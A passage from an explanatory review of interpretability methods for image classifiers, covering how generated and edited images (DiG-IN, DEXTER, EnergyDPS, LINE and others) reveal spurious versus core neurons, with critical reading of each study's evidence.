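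| Fiddler crab 2 | 1.31 (86%) | 10.06 (0%) | 3.10 (95%) |
| Prairie chicken 1 | 3.23 (87%) | 14.07 (62%) | 5.88 (97%) |
| Prairie chicken 2 | 3.28 (57%) | 14.51 (80%) | 6.78 (80%) |

The feature attacks reached about two to three times the activation, but the results consist mostly of artificial patterns. The attacks also removed all confidence in "fiddler crab", even though neuron 870 is among the five neurons that contribute most to that class. Its weight is positive, so a higher activation adds to the class score. The attacks must therefore have changed other neurons too, lowering the rest of the fiddler crab score or raising the scores of other classes.

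A feature attack is therefore a poor guide to how a cue affects a prediction, even when its patterns help show what the neuron detects. DiG-IN's moderate edits are better for studying that effect, because the result still looks like a photograph the classifier might receive. An advantage of the feature attack is that everything it adds comes from the classifier, while a generator can add content of its own.

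Augustin and colleagues say their edits strongly suggest that sand and dry grass are harmful spurious features, meaning that they can trigger the class without the animal. The edits in the tables don't test this directly, because the animal is present in every image. They show only that, without the sand, the network fails to recognise many of the crabs.

### Adding the cue to photographs of other classes

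Augustin and colleagues tested whether a cue is enough by editing photographs of other classes. Instead of single neurons, they used neural PCA components (combinations of neurons), and chose two that Neuhaus and colleagues had found harmful. The "great white shark" component responds to water and foam, and the "fireboat" component responds to water jets. They searched for edits that raised the component's contribution to the class score while preserving the object in the photograph.

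| Photograph shows | Component of | Contribution before and after | Confidence in the component's class, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireboat | Great white shark | −2.85 → 3.38 | 2% → 29% |
| American alligator | Great white shark | −3.53 → 1.01 | 9% → 41% |
| Grey whale | Fireboat | −1.02 → 5.10 | 0% → 97% |
| Pirate ship | Fireboat | −1.20 → 2.63 | 22% → 99% |

In the first two edits, the water's surface changed and the network's prediction became "great white shark", with confidences of 29 and 41 per cent, the highest of any class. The boat and the alligator were still visible, and Augustin and colleagues saw no part of a shark in the pictures. The change in the water therefore outweighed the evidence for the boat and the alligator, which is harder than triggering a prediction on an empty sea.

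There are only four such edits, and the absence of shark features was judged by eye. A faint shape or texture that people overlook could still influence the network. The photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected don't have this problem, since nobody edited them, but they may contain other cues besides the intended one. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, but both indicate that water jets can make a network predict "fireboat".

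The effect of lowering a component is harder to interpret than the effect of lowering a neuron. An activation in the last layer can't fall below zero, so lowering it removes whatever the neuron detects. A component's contribution can become negative, and Augustin and colleagues note that the negative range can correspond to a different feature. When they lowered the flower component for "cabbage butterfly" in six images, the average confidence fell from 78 to 8 per cent, but some of that fall may be due to something the edit added.

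### Measuring how much of the activation lies outside the object

Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of the activation of neurons labelled spurious falls on the background. They took edited photographs in which the neuron's activation had been raised, used HQ-SAM with manual guidance to outline the class object, and discarded images in which the object had disappeared or filled the frame. They then made a heatmap of the neuron's activation and calculated the share outside the outline, which ranges from 0 if all of the activation is on the object to 1 if all of it is on the background.

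For the heatmap they used HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, developed to mark the places that raise a class score. It multiplies each value in the last grids by the gradient of the score with respect to that value, and adds up the results at each position. For a single last-layer neuron of a ResNet-50, whose activation is the average of the 49 values in its own grid, the gradient is 1/49 for each of these values and 0 for every other grid. The heatmap is therefore just the neuron's grid, since the factor of 1/49 makes no difference once the computer rescales the map to add up to 1. This leaves

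share outside = (sum of the grid's values outside the object) / (sum of all its values)

if the outline is drawn on the grid. In practice, the computer enlarges the grid to the size of the image first. With a grid of only four values, 6, 2, 1 and 1, and a crab covering the last two positions, the share outside is 8/10, or 0.8.

Augustin and colleagues give results for eight neurons:

| Class | Neuron | Salient ImageNet label | Share outside the object | Mean activation |
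|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 870 | Spurious | 0.86 | 3.14 |
| American alligator | 341 | Spurious | 0.83 | 5.76 |
| Prairie chicken | 565 | Spurious | 0.82 | 6.45 |
| Great white shark | 1697 | Spurious | 0.77 | 5.22 |
| Fiddler crab | 952 | Core | 0.50 | 7.07 |
| Prairie chicken | 1297 | Core | 0.44 | 5.29 |
| Koala | 1571 | Core | 0.33 | 6.73 |
| Leonberg (a dog breed) | 1065 | Core | 0.31 | 5.86 |

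Each of the four spurious neurons has a higher share than any of the four core neurons. If the shares had nothing to do with the labels, this order would occur by chance once in 70 times. That is fairly good evidence for a link if the eight neurons were picked without regard to the result. But they are eight clear cases out of Salient ImageNet's 5,000 pairs, so they are little evidence about the pairs on which the crowd workers disagreed.

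The check also has no threshold for calling a neuron spurious. Any cut-off between 0.51 and 0.76 would sort these eight neurons correctly, but a neuron with a share of 0.6 would be core under some of those cut-offs and spurious under others. To choose a cut-off fairly, researchers would have to set it using some neurons and test it on others.

Choosing a single cut-off is difficult because the share depends on the size of the object. Suppose a crab covers 15 per cent of the picture. A neuron that is equally active everywhere, and so does not distinguish the crab from the background, would have a share of 0.85, almost the same as the sand neuron's. If a koala covers half of its picture, the same neuron would have a share of 0.5. Dividing the share by the fraction of the picture that the background covers would correct for this, and an evenly active neuron would then always score 1.

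Comparing neurons within a class partly avoids the problem, because the animals should be roughly similar in size. The table allows this for two classes, "fiddler crab" (shares of 0.86 and 0.50) and "prairie chicken" (0.82 and 0.44). These gaps are better evidence than the difference between classes such as alligator and Leonberg.

The editing method also raises the shares. The penalty protects the object, so the easiest way to increase any neuron's activation is to add something to the background. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the share even for core neurons, which may explain why half of the activation of a core fiddler crab neuron lies outside the crab. They argue that core neurons still had lower shares than spurious ones. This is reasonable for comparing the two groups, but the individual values remain hard to interpret. A neuron that responds equally to crabs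 and sand could get a high share because sand was the only one the search could add freely. Measuring the share on unedited photographs would remove this bias.

The labels used to judge the measurement aren't independent of it either. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers saw heatmaps made from the same 7 by 7 grids, and based most of their answers on where the highlighted region fell. The check measures where the same grid is active in new, edited images. It shows that the location is consistent and replaces a worker's impression with a number, but it gives no independent evidence that the workers were right. If a neuron's heatmap falls on the background for a misleading reason, the workers' label and the share can be wrong for the same reason. This can happen because each value in the last grid can depend on a large part of the image, so activity over the sand might be due partly to a crab beside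 it.

### What DiG-IN can miss

Augustin and colleagues aimed to show one concept per neuron rather than everything the neuron responds to. Starting from a single object favours whichever subject activates the neuron most. For a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, the picture might show only cats. The problem would be worse for the medical neurons that switched between the lesion and the coloured patch, since a convincing picture of either would suggest the wrong label for many photographs. One could start the search from each object on CogAgent's list and keep every picture with a high activation, but this would take much more computation.

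The method is also limited by what Stable Diffusion can draw. If the generator can't generate a concept at all, the search may fail to reveal that a classifier depends on it. Augustin and colleagues encountered this problem with classes, though not with neurons. When they tried to turn a Welsh springer spaniel into a Clumber spaniel, the generator didn't associate "Clumber" with a dog and drew a person. The search restored the background but not the dog, and the classifier's confidence in the intended class reached only 3 per cent. Stable Diffusion can also draw familiar subjects badly, and the pictures for one neuron have its typical malformed hands and feet. Medical scans and other specialised images are likely to be harder still.

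Edits can also fail because HQ-SAM outlines the wrong area, which makes the penalty protect the wrong part of the picture. Even with a good outline, 20 rounds of the search are sometimes too few to both change the activation and preserve the photograph. More rounds would take longer, and DiG-IN is already slower than ordinary use of Stable Diffusion. Augustin and colleagues suggest using faster versions of the generator that need one to eight denoising steps.

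The paper's user study concerns a different kind of edit, the class counterfactual, which changes the object and protects the background, for example to turn one bird into another. Thirty people compared DiG-IN with an older diffusion method on up to 30 pairs of edited photographs, drawn at random from cases where both methods had reached high confidence in the new class. They preferred DiG-IN's version in 59.5 per cent of comparisons and the older method's in 18.1 per cent, and rated the rest equal. They also judged 76.0 per cent of DiG-IN's images realistic, against 40.4 per cent for the older method. None of the questions concerned neurons, so the study doesn't show whether people who see DiG-IN's pictures can predict when a neuron will activate.

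## 2023 to 2026: searching for a prompt, or steering the diffusion model directly

DiG-IN adjusts more than a million numbers to generate one picture, and it has to search again for each new picture of the same neuron. Other methods use diffusion models more simply. Some search for a single prompt that makes the model generate many pictures that activate the neuron. Others use no prompt and correct each denoising step with the neuron's gradient.

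### One prompt for many pictures

*Diffexplainer* (2024) introduced a method, DiffExplainer, that searches for a prompt. The generator's text encoder represents each word of a prompt as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the versions of Stable Diffusion used here. DiffExplainer keeps some words fixed and adds a few vectors that the search can change freely. For a neuron with activation s, it looks for the prompt that maximises

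average of s(x), over the pictures x that the generator draws from the prompt

Each picture starts from different noise, because vectors fitted to a single noise sample would no longer produce good pictures from any other. DiffExplainer also uses a faster generator that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, which makes the backward pass practical.

With five free vectors, the search adjusts 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers, slightly fewer than DGN-AM did in 2016. Comparing the pictures from one prompt helps show which details are unnecessary, as comparing results from several starting codes did in the earlier search. The vectors don't have to match real words, so nobody can read the prompt itself.

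### How DEXTER finds real words

Several of the same researchers then developed DEXTER, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It allows only real words in the prompt, and chooses them with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. *DEXTER* describes each round of the search as follows:

1. BERT receives a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", preceded by one adjustable vector of 768 numbers.
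2. For each blank, BERT scores all 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. The computer adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, so likely words come up often but others also get a chance.
3. A table translates the chosen words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A word with no counterpart becomes a row of zeros, which makes a useless prompt, so the search learns to avoid such words.
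4. Stable Diffusion draws one picture in four denoising steps, and the classifier processes it.
5. The computer calculates the loss, which is −a for a neuron with activation a, or −log p for a class with probability p. It then adjusts the vector in front of the sentence to lower this loss. BERT, the generator and the classifier stay fixed.

Picking a word is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation. The gradient still has to pass through the classifier, every denoising step, the text encoder and BERT. In early trials, it was often too small to guide the search by the time it reached the vector.

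DEXTER therefore remembers the best word found so far for each blank, and adds this term to the loss:

−log(BERT's probability for the remembered word)

If BERT gives the remembered word a probability of 0.05, the term is 3.0, and at 0.5 it is 0.7. The term's gradient passes only through BERT, so it doesn't fade in the same way. A new word replaces the remembered one only if its average loss, over all the rounds that used it, is lower than the remembered word's loss. Suppose the remembered word is "snow", with a loss of 1.6, and "fence" has had losses of 2.4, 2.6 and 1.0. The average for "fence" is 2.0, so "snow" stays, even though the latest picture of a fence had a lower loss. This rule doesn't protect against a word whose loss happens to be unusually low the first time it is used.

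### DEXTER's test on 30 classes

The researchers tested the prompts on the robust ResNet-50 that supplied Salient ImageNet's neurons. They used the 15 classes in which crowd workers had labelled all five neurons spurious, and 15 randomly chosen classes in which all five were core. Stable Diffusion drew 100 pictures from each prompt, and the score is the number that the classifier assigned to the intended class. The table gives averages and standard deviations across classes:

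| Prompt | 15 classes with spurious neurons | 15 classes with core neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 ± 38.86 | 86.40 ± 23.83 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 ± 40.78 | 78.53 ± 34.02 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 ± 41.07 | 47.66 ± 44.80 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 ± 31.20 | 87.86 ± 15.14 |

DEXTER beats the class name by about 20 pictures in the first group and by a negligible amount in the second. The spreads are large because some classes reached 100 pictures and others only about 20. With 15 classes, the averages of 43 and 63 are each uncertain by 8 to 10 points, so the difference between them is only suggestive. A class-by-class comparison would show more clearly whether the difference is real.

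Removing the extra term from the loss lowered the average over all 30 classes from 75.43 to 11.83. For prompts with only one blank, it lowered the score from 43.93 to 23.73.

The scores count class predictions, not the activations of the labelled neurons, so a high score in the first column doesn't show that a spurious feature caused the predictions. In one run for "patio", the remembered words changed from "head" and "book" to "courtyard" and "terrace", and then to "patio" itself. A prompt that names the class will usually produce an image of the object, which can't show whether the surroundings alone would have been enough for the class to be predicted.

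A more informative test used a classifier trained on photographs in which most water birds are on water and most land birds are on land. For water birds, four runs with a single blank found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and for land birds they found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". None of these words names a bird, so the background alone seems to trigger the predictions, unless Stable Diffusion added birds to the images. The researchers then used the words to sort the training photographs by background and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 90.5 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent after ordinary training. But the cue was very strong and known in advance, so the test doesn't show how well DEXTER finds cues that nobody expects.

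In another check, a language model wrote a report on each of the 30 classes from captions of DEXTER's pictures. The researchers added a visual cue from the report to the class name and generated 100 new pictures. The average score rose from 64.73 to 81.06, higher than the score for DEXTER's own prompts. For "puck", it rose from 0 to 79, which fits Neuhaus and colleagues' conclusion that a network had never learned what a puck looks like. For "rifle", the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the score by 17. The test shows that most cues help the classifier, but it doesn't show that they are enough without the object, because the class name stayed in the prompt.

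### DEXTER's pictures of single neurons

For single neurons, DEXTER uses a prompt with one blank. Its main example is the class "dog sled", for which Salient ImageNet lists five spurious neurons. *DEXTER* reports that none of the pictures for these five neurons includes a sled. This supports the crowd workers' labels, because the search uses neither heatmaps nor training photographs. But this example covers only one class, and a prompt with a single free word can't describe a neuron that responds to two things.

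The researchers also asked 100 crowd workers to compare such pictures with photographs. Each worker saw 15 generated pictures, each next to a photograph with a heatmap marking the area that activated the neuron, and chose the kind of similarity they saw. Workers more often chose a shared subject or setting for DEXTER's pictures, and shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's. They also chose "none" more often for DiffExplainer's. The difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

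The workers judged how well a picture matched the marked area, so the study relies on the heatmap being correct. When a heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, a picture of fur would count as a good match even if the neuron responds only to the wires.

### Steering each denoising step

In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues presented a method that needs neither a prompt nor a repeated search. They wanted to generate images that would excite neurons in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. Their networks predicted the firing rates of 1,244 such neurons from the image the animal was viewing.

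Pierzchlewicz and colleagues shift the diffusion model's noise prediction at every step, so that removing the noise also raises the neuron's predicted response. The networks that predict this response were trained only on clean photographs and might not work on noisy ones. The method therefore computes the clean picture implied by the noise prediction and takes the gradient of the predicted response to that picture. It rescales the gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by a constant, the energy scale. A larger constant produces a higher response and a less natural picture.

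*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* compared the method with gradient ascent on pixels for 90 neurons. It also tested the pictures on networks of a different design, to check whether they depended on quirks of one network. The average predicted response rose from 5.51 to 6.53 for pictures made with the first design, and from 4.42 to 5.50 for pictures made with the second. Each picture took 46 seconds instead of 219. According to the abstract, pictures made with settings that favour naturalness did about as well as a selection of strongly activating photographs. The networks predicted all these responses; none were recorded from the animals.

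### The distribution that EnergyDPS aims for

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied a similar kind of steering to artificial networks in a method called EnergyDPS. They started from the idea that a set of pictures of a neuron should activate it strongly on average and otherwise stay as close as possible to natural images.

Let p(x) be the probability of a natural image x, and s(x) the neuron's activation. They look for a new distribution q with an average activation of at least m that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

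KL(q‖p) = sum over all images of q(x) × log(q(x)/p(x))

To solve this, one adds a multiplier β for the condition on the activation and a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(x) is zero:

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + μ = 0

Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = p(x) × exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is called an exponentially tilted distribution. The value of β depends on m, and at β = 0 the distribution is just that of natural images.

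Suppose there are only two types of image. Type A makes up 99 per cent of natural images and has an activation of 1, while type B makes up 1 per cent and has an activation of 5.

| β | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Share of type B | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.99 × e¹ = 2.69 | 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 | 36% | 2.42 |
| 2 | 0.99 × e² = 7.32 | 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220.3 | 97% | 4.87 |

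Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of type B by e⁴, or about 55. At β = 1, the samples include both type B, which produces the strongest response, and images that usually produce a weaker one. At β = 2, nearly all of them are type B.

In the formula, the tilt depends on an image only through its activation, so images with the same activation keep their natural proportions. If a neuron responds only to sand, and a tenth of the natural images with a certain amount of sand also show a crab, then a tenth of the samples with that activation show one too. This makes the samples better for labelling the neuron as core or spurious than top images drawn only from the class "fiddler crab", where nearly every picture contains a crab. But a cue that almost never appears without the object in natural images will almost never appear without it in the samples either.

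### The approximation in each step

To sample from this distribution, a diffusion model needs a version of it for every level of noise. Let x_t be the noisy picture at step t, and p_t the distribution of natural images with that much noise. The tilted version is proportional to

p_t(x_t) × average of exp(βs(x₀)), over the clean images x₀ that could underlie x_t

The gradient of the logarithm of the first factor gives ordinary denoising, and that of the second gives the correction. Computing the correction exactly would require averaging over all possible clean images at every step.

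EnergyDPS adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. As *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) explains, DPS replaces the average over possible clean images with the value at a single image, the average clean image x̂₀. In EnergyDPS, the logarithm then cancels the exponential, and the update becomes

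x_{t−1} = (ordinary denoising step) + ζ_t × β × (gradient of s(x̂₀) with respect to x_t)

where ζ_t is a step size.

In the two-type example, if a noisy picture is equally likely to become type A or type B and β is 1, the logarithm of the exact average is log((e¹ + e⁵)/2), or about 4.3. If the average of the two images has an activation of 3, EnergyDPS uses 3 instead, an error of about 1.3. The average image may also be a blur that hardly activates the neuron. The error should be largest in the early steps, when the noisy picture could still become many different things.

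Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact correction would produce exact samples, but acknowledge that their step only approximates it. Researchers disagree about what such steps produce. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that DPS is closer to finding a peak than to sampling, which would explain why its results vary so little. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) treats DPS as aiming at the full distribution, and searching for peaks as a different procedure that matches it only in special cases. EnergyDPS also switches off the steering whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap that isn't in the formula for the tilted distribution. So its pictures may not be fair samples from that distribution.

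### The arguments against peaks, top images and prompts

This uncertainty matters because Zhou and colleagues reject activation maximisation for returning a peak. They illustrate the problem with a normal distribution in which every value has mean 0 and variance 1. With 150,528 values, as in an ordinary input image, the peak, or most probable point, is the one where every value is zero. A typical sample lies about √150,528, or 388, away from it, and the probability that a sample falls within half that distance is less than e⁻²¹¹⁶⁸. The peak therefore resembles practically none of the samples. Natural images don't follow a normal distribution, so although the example proves that a peak can be unrepresentative, it doesn't show how unrepresentative a particular optimised picture is.

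They object to top activating images because the selection depends on a cutoff. High activations are rare, so most images above a cutoff lie just above it, and a small change in the cutoff can change much of the selection. They also prove that, for the same average activation, a tilted distribution is at least as close to natural images as one with a cutoff. In a two-dimensional example with an average activation of 6, raising the average by 0.08 changed the distribution with a cutoff about twice as much as the tilted one. This is a sound objection to treating top images as a summary of everything that activates a neuron, but it doesn't show that top images are less useful to people, who learned more from photographs than from optimised pictures in the earlier experiments.

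The argument against prompts is that each prompt produces one particular distribution of pictures, and the distribution one wants may not be among them. If q* is the tilted distribution with average activation m, any prompt's distribution q that reaches the same average satisfies

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*)

The last term is the shortfall from being limited to prompts. It is small for something like "lake", but may be large for a texture that has no name. In one example, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature where other methods reached about 15.

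The theorem doesn't establish how large the disadvantage is in practice. On 100 other features, DiffExplainer reached an average activation of 15.34, close to EnergyDPS's 16.20. Its free vectors could evidently activate those features, so its disadvantage there must be in how the pictures look. The argument also applies less directly to DiG-IN, which changes the text encoding at every denoising step and isn't limited to images that a single prompt can produce.

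### How clear people found the pictures

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For each of 100 randomly chosen features, they made four pictures with each of three methods, which they tuned to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models, who weren't told which method had made the pictures, described what each set of four pictures had in common, then rated how clear it was from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

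| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The paper reports overall average human ratings of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, the method that fixes the strength of every wave in the image. However, the four individual scores average to 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02 respectively, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. The order of those two is therefore uncertain, but all six raters put EnergyDPS first. Its lead over MACO varied widely between raters, and was 0.13 points for one and 2.55 for another.

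The ratings don't show whether the pictures accurately depict what the feature responds to. Four clear pictures of crabs on sand could get a 4 whether the feature responds to crabs, to sand or to both. Nobody used the raters' descriptions to predict activations for new photographs, or removed the shared concept from a picture to see whether the activation fell. The raters didn't see top activating photographs for comparison. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare EnergyDPS with DiG-IN, or with the 2023 method for macaque neurons, whose steering is very similar.

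Automatic measures of image quality have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a generator trained only on photographs of faces, which is a poor prior for features that respond to wings or candles. Its pictures scored lower than the usual generator's, but higher than MACO's on both measures (0.48 against 0.42, and 6.74 against 4.49). A good generator can evidently raise such scores even when trained on the wrong subject matter.

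One of their examples is relevant to core and spurious labels. They made pictures for a single feature at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the pictures mostly showed green surfaces and white lines, as on a tennis court. At high levels, they all showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone labelling the feature for the class "tennis ball" would probably call it core after seeing only the high-activation pictures, but might call it spurious after seeing the low-activation ones. This is only one feature, and the generator may have added some of the court itself, but the example shows that a set of extreme pictures could leave out some of what a feature responds to.

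Zhou and colleagues also ran a pilot study to test whether single neurons are harder to visualise than sparse autoencoder features. They used EnergyDPS to visualise 100 randomly chosen units of each kind, and GPT-5.4 to rate the images.

| Units | Average clarity | Share of units rated above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

They take the method's much lower success on neurons as support for the idea that a single neuron often mixes several concepts. It also means their main results don't carry over to neurons. No person rated these pictures. The neurons came from DINOv3. Neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier could be easier to picture, because training ties them more closely to named classes.

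EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Finding the top photographs for a feature took 4,252 seconds because it required running all of ImageNet through the network. But a single run can record the activations of every feature, so using photographs is faster when there are thousands of features to examine.

### Vis-Lens: editing a code without a search

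*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) presented Vis-Lens, a method that moves most of the computation into training. It starts from an existing photograph. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, turns the photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, converts this list to a code. Changing the code and decoding it gives a new list, from which Stable Diffusion generates the edited picture.

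The training arranges the codes by activation. Let r be the activation of the chosen unit for a training photograph, rescaled so that the average is zero. If r is positive, training pulls the photograph's code towards one fixed centre, and otherwise towards another. The pull depends on a standard deviation of about λ/|r|, where λ is a constant, and the penalty for a code at distance d from its centre along one dimension is

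d² / (2 × (standard deviation)²)

With λ = 1 and a distance of 1, a photograph with r = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a penalty of 2. One with r = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 2 and a penalty of 0.125. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly therefore gather closely around the positive centre, while those that hardly affect it stay spread out.

To raise the activation for a new photograph, Vis-Lens moves its code z part of the way to the positive centre:

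new z = α × (centre) + (1 − α) × z

It uses the other centre to lower the activation. Editing another photograph needs no further search, but a different unit needs a newly trained autoencoder.

Most of the tests concern regions of the human brain, with a separate network predicting their activity. Zhao and Wang compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, which moves the CLIP numbers along one straight line, forwards to raise the activity and backwards to lower it. When the aim was to lower activity, Vis-Lens lowered the predicted activity more than BrainACTIV did in all seven regions, and BrainACTIV raised it instead in four. When the aim was to raise activity, each method did better in three regions, and they tied in the seventh.

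There is less evidence for artificial networks. The photographs that most activated one unit showed green plants and insects, and Vis-Lens produced pictures with the same combination that activated the unit more than BrainACTIV's did. Vis-Lens also raised the activation of a unit in a vision transformer more than BrainACTIV did, but the unit's concept remained unclear. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, Vis-Lens changed the activations more than an ordinary autoencoder did and kept the pictures more similar to the originals. The similarity score covers the whole image, and Vis-Lens has no mask like DiG-IN's to protect the class object.

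The plant and insect example also shows why the method is risky for labelling features as core or spurious. The basic edit uses only the activations recorded for the training photographs, not the unit's gradient. If insects usually appear on green plants in those photographs, codes near the positive centre will encode both, even if the unit responds only to the plants. Moving a photograph's code towards that centre may then add an insect that has no effect on the activation.

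## 2025 to 2026: neurons described in words, and tests of the descriptions

Labelling a neuron as core or spurious requires deciding what it detects and whether that is part of the class object. Salient ImageNet's crowd workers did both at once when they marked a highlighted region as object or background. In newer systems, a language model first names what activates the neuron, for example "snow", and a second step decides whether the named thing belongs to the class. Either step can fail without the other, because naming depends on how the network behaves, while the second step depends on what the class name means. If the name is wrong, the neuron can be mislabelled even when the second step judges that name correctly.

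### LINE: propose a name, draw it, measure the activation

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, search for a name by trial and error. Their method needs only the neuron's activations and no gradients, so it works with newer image generators than DEXTER's. For one neuron, it goes as follows:

1. The computer runs 50 photographs of each ImageNet class through the network. The five class names with the highest average activation go on a scoreboard, together with five random class names.
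2. An image generator draws five pictures for each name, with varying angles and lighting. The neuron's average activation for these pictures is the name's score.
3. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the scoreboard and a list of its earlier proposals, and proposes a new name of one to three words.
4. The generator draws the new name, and the computer adds its score to the scoreboard.
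5. After ten rounds of steps 3 and 4, the language model proposes a name that summarises the three best ones, and this also gets a score. The name with the highest score becomes the label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues publish a full run for one neuron of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model proposed "flat surface" in the second round, which scored 0.11, and "weightlifting" in the third, which scored 1.46 and became the label. None of the later proposals scored above 0.72, and three of the ten proposals repeated names already on the scoreboard. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. After "weightlifting", the language model kept proposing gym equipment and never returned to the pool table, which might activate the neuron for a separate reason. The method can therefore miss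 part of what a mixed neuron responds to.

To test the labels, Zaigrajew and colleagues calculated how often a picture generated from a label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. LINE averaged 95 per cent across six networks, with 100 neurons each, compared with 84 per cent for the best of three older methods. Using the same generator for the search and the test favours LINE. When the search used a different generator, the figure was 93 per cent.

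In a second test, the researchers used SigLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to score how well each label fits each of a set of real photographs, and correlated these scores with the activations. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE and 0.045 for the best label on the initial scoreboard, which includes no proposals from the language model. The loop evidently finds labels whose pictures activate a neuron more, but these labels are hardly better at predicting its response to ordinary photographs. Joining the three best labels with "and" raised the correlation to 0.072, which suggests that one short label often leaves out part of what a neuron responds to.

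### LINE and DEXTER on the same 30 neurons

Both methods named the five most important neurons for each of six Salient ImageNet classes. Crowd workers had labelled all five neurons core in each of the first three classes and spurious in each of the last three. The names are in the same order in both columns.

| Class | Names from DEXTER | Names from LINE |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep (core) | tractor, truck, tractor, truck, ford | golf cart, European fire salamander, tractor, pickup, limousine |
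| Daisy (core) | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |
| Rifle (core) | pistol, gun, rifle, gun, pistol | revolver, tripod, grand piano, gun accessory, revolver |
| Patio (spurious) | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, iPod, golf cart, barber chair |
| Bathing cap (spurious) | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
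| Seat belt (spurious) | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the agreement on the core classes as strong. The two methods' descriptions are similar for four of the jeep neurons and three of the rifle neurons, but for only one daisy neuron, neuron 595, which Salient ImageNet lists as spurious for "bee".

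A judge who saw only LINE's names would wrongly call at least six of the 15 core neurons spurious, because salamanders, cockatoos, beetles, spiders, tripods and pianos are not parts of jeeps, daisies or rifles. Colour may explain some of these names, since a sulphur-crested cockatoo is white and yellow like a daisy. LINE starts from ImageNet's class names, and a name can be chosen because its pictures happen to have the right colour or shape.

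DEXTER's names fit the core classes better, but four neurons called "daisy" could be detecting petals, yellow centres or whole flowers. The choice of method could also decide whether one bathing cap neuron is labelled core or spurious, since DEXTER named it "baby", which is clearly spurious, while LINE named it "shower cap", which a judge might accept as core.

LINE's pictures activated the neurons more than DEXTER's on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's. One of LINE's failures was the neuron it named "graduation attire". Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this failure to a starting list unrelated to the neuron and to a feature that is hard to describe.

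### Comparing similar photographs with different activations

Cats often sit in cartons, so the images that most activate a carton-detecting neuron may be full of cats. A language model that sees only those images may well name the neuron "cat". For each strongly activating photograph, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, add the photograph that CLIP rates most similar among those whose activation is below the neuron's average. If the added photograph shows a cat without a carton, the cat is probably not what activates the neuron.

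They first use these pairs to propose names. A model that processes both images and text receives nine strongly activating photographs and their nine counterparts, and lists three things that appear in all of the first group and none of the second. For 200 sparse autoencoder features, this gave 529 different names out of 600, compared with 390 when the model received only the strongly activating photographs. The new names also correlated up to 18 per cent better with the activations for all but one of the models tested.

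The pairs then help to choose among the candidate names. Let p be CLIP's list of numbers for a strongly activating photograph and n the list for its counterpart, both scaled to length 1. Contrastive Semantic Projection calculates

v = p − γ(p · n)n

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. It adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to photographs with higher activations, and picks the name whose own CLIP list matches the total best.

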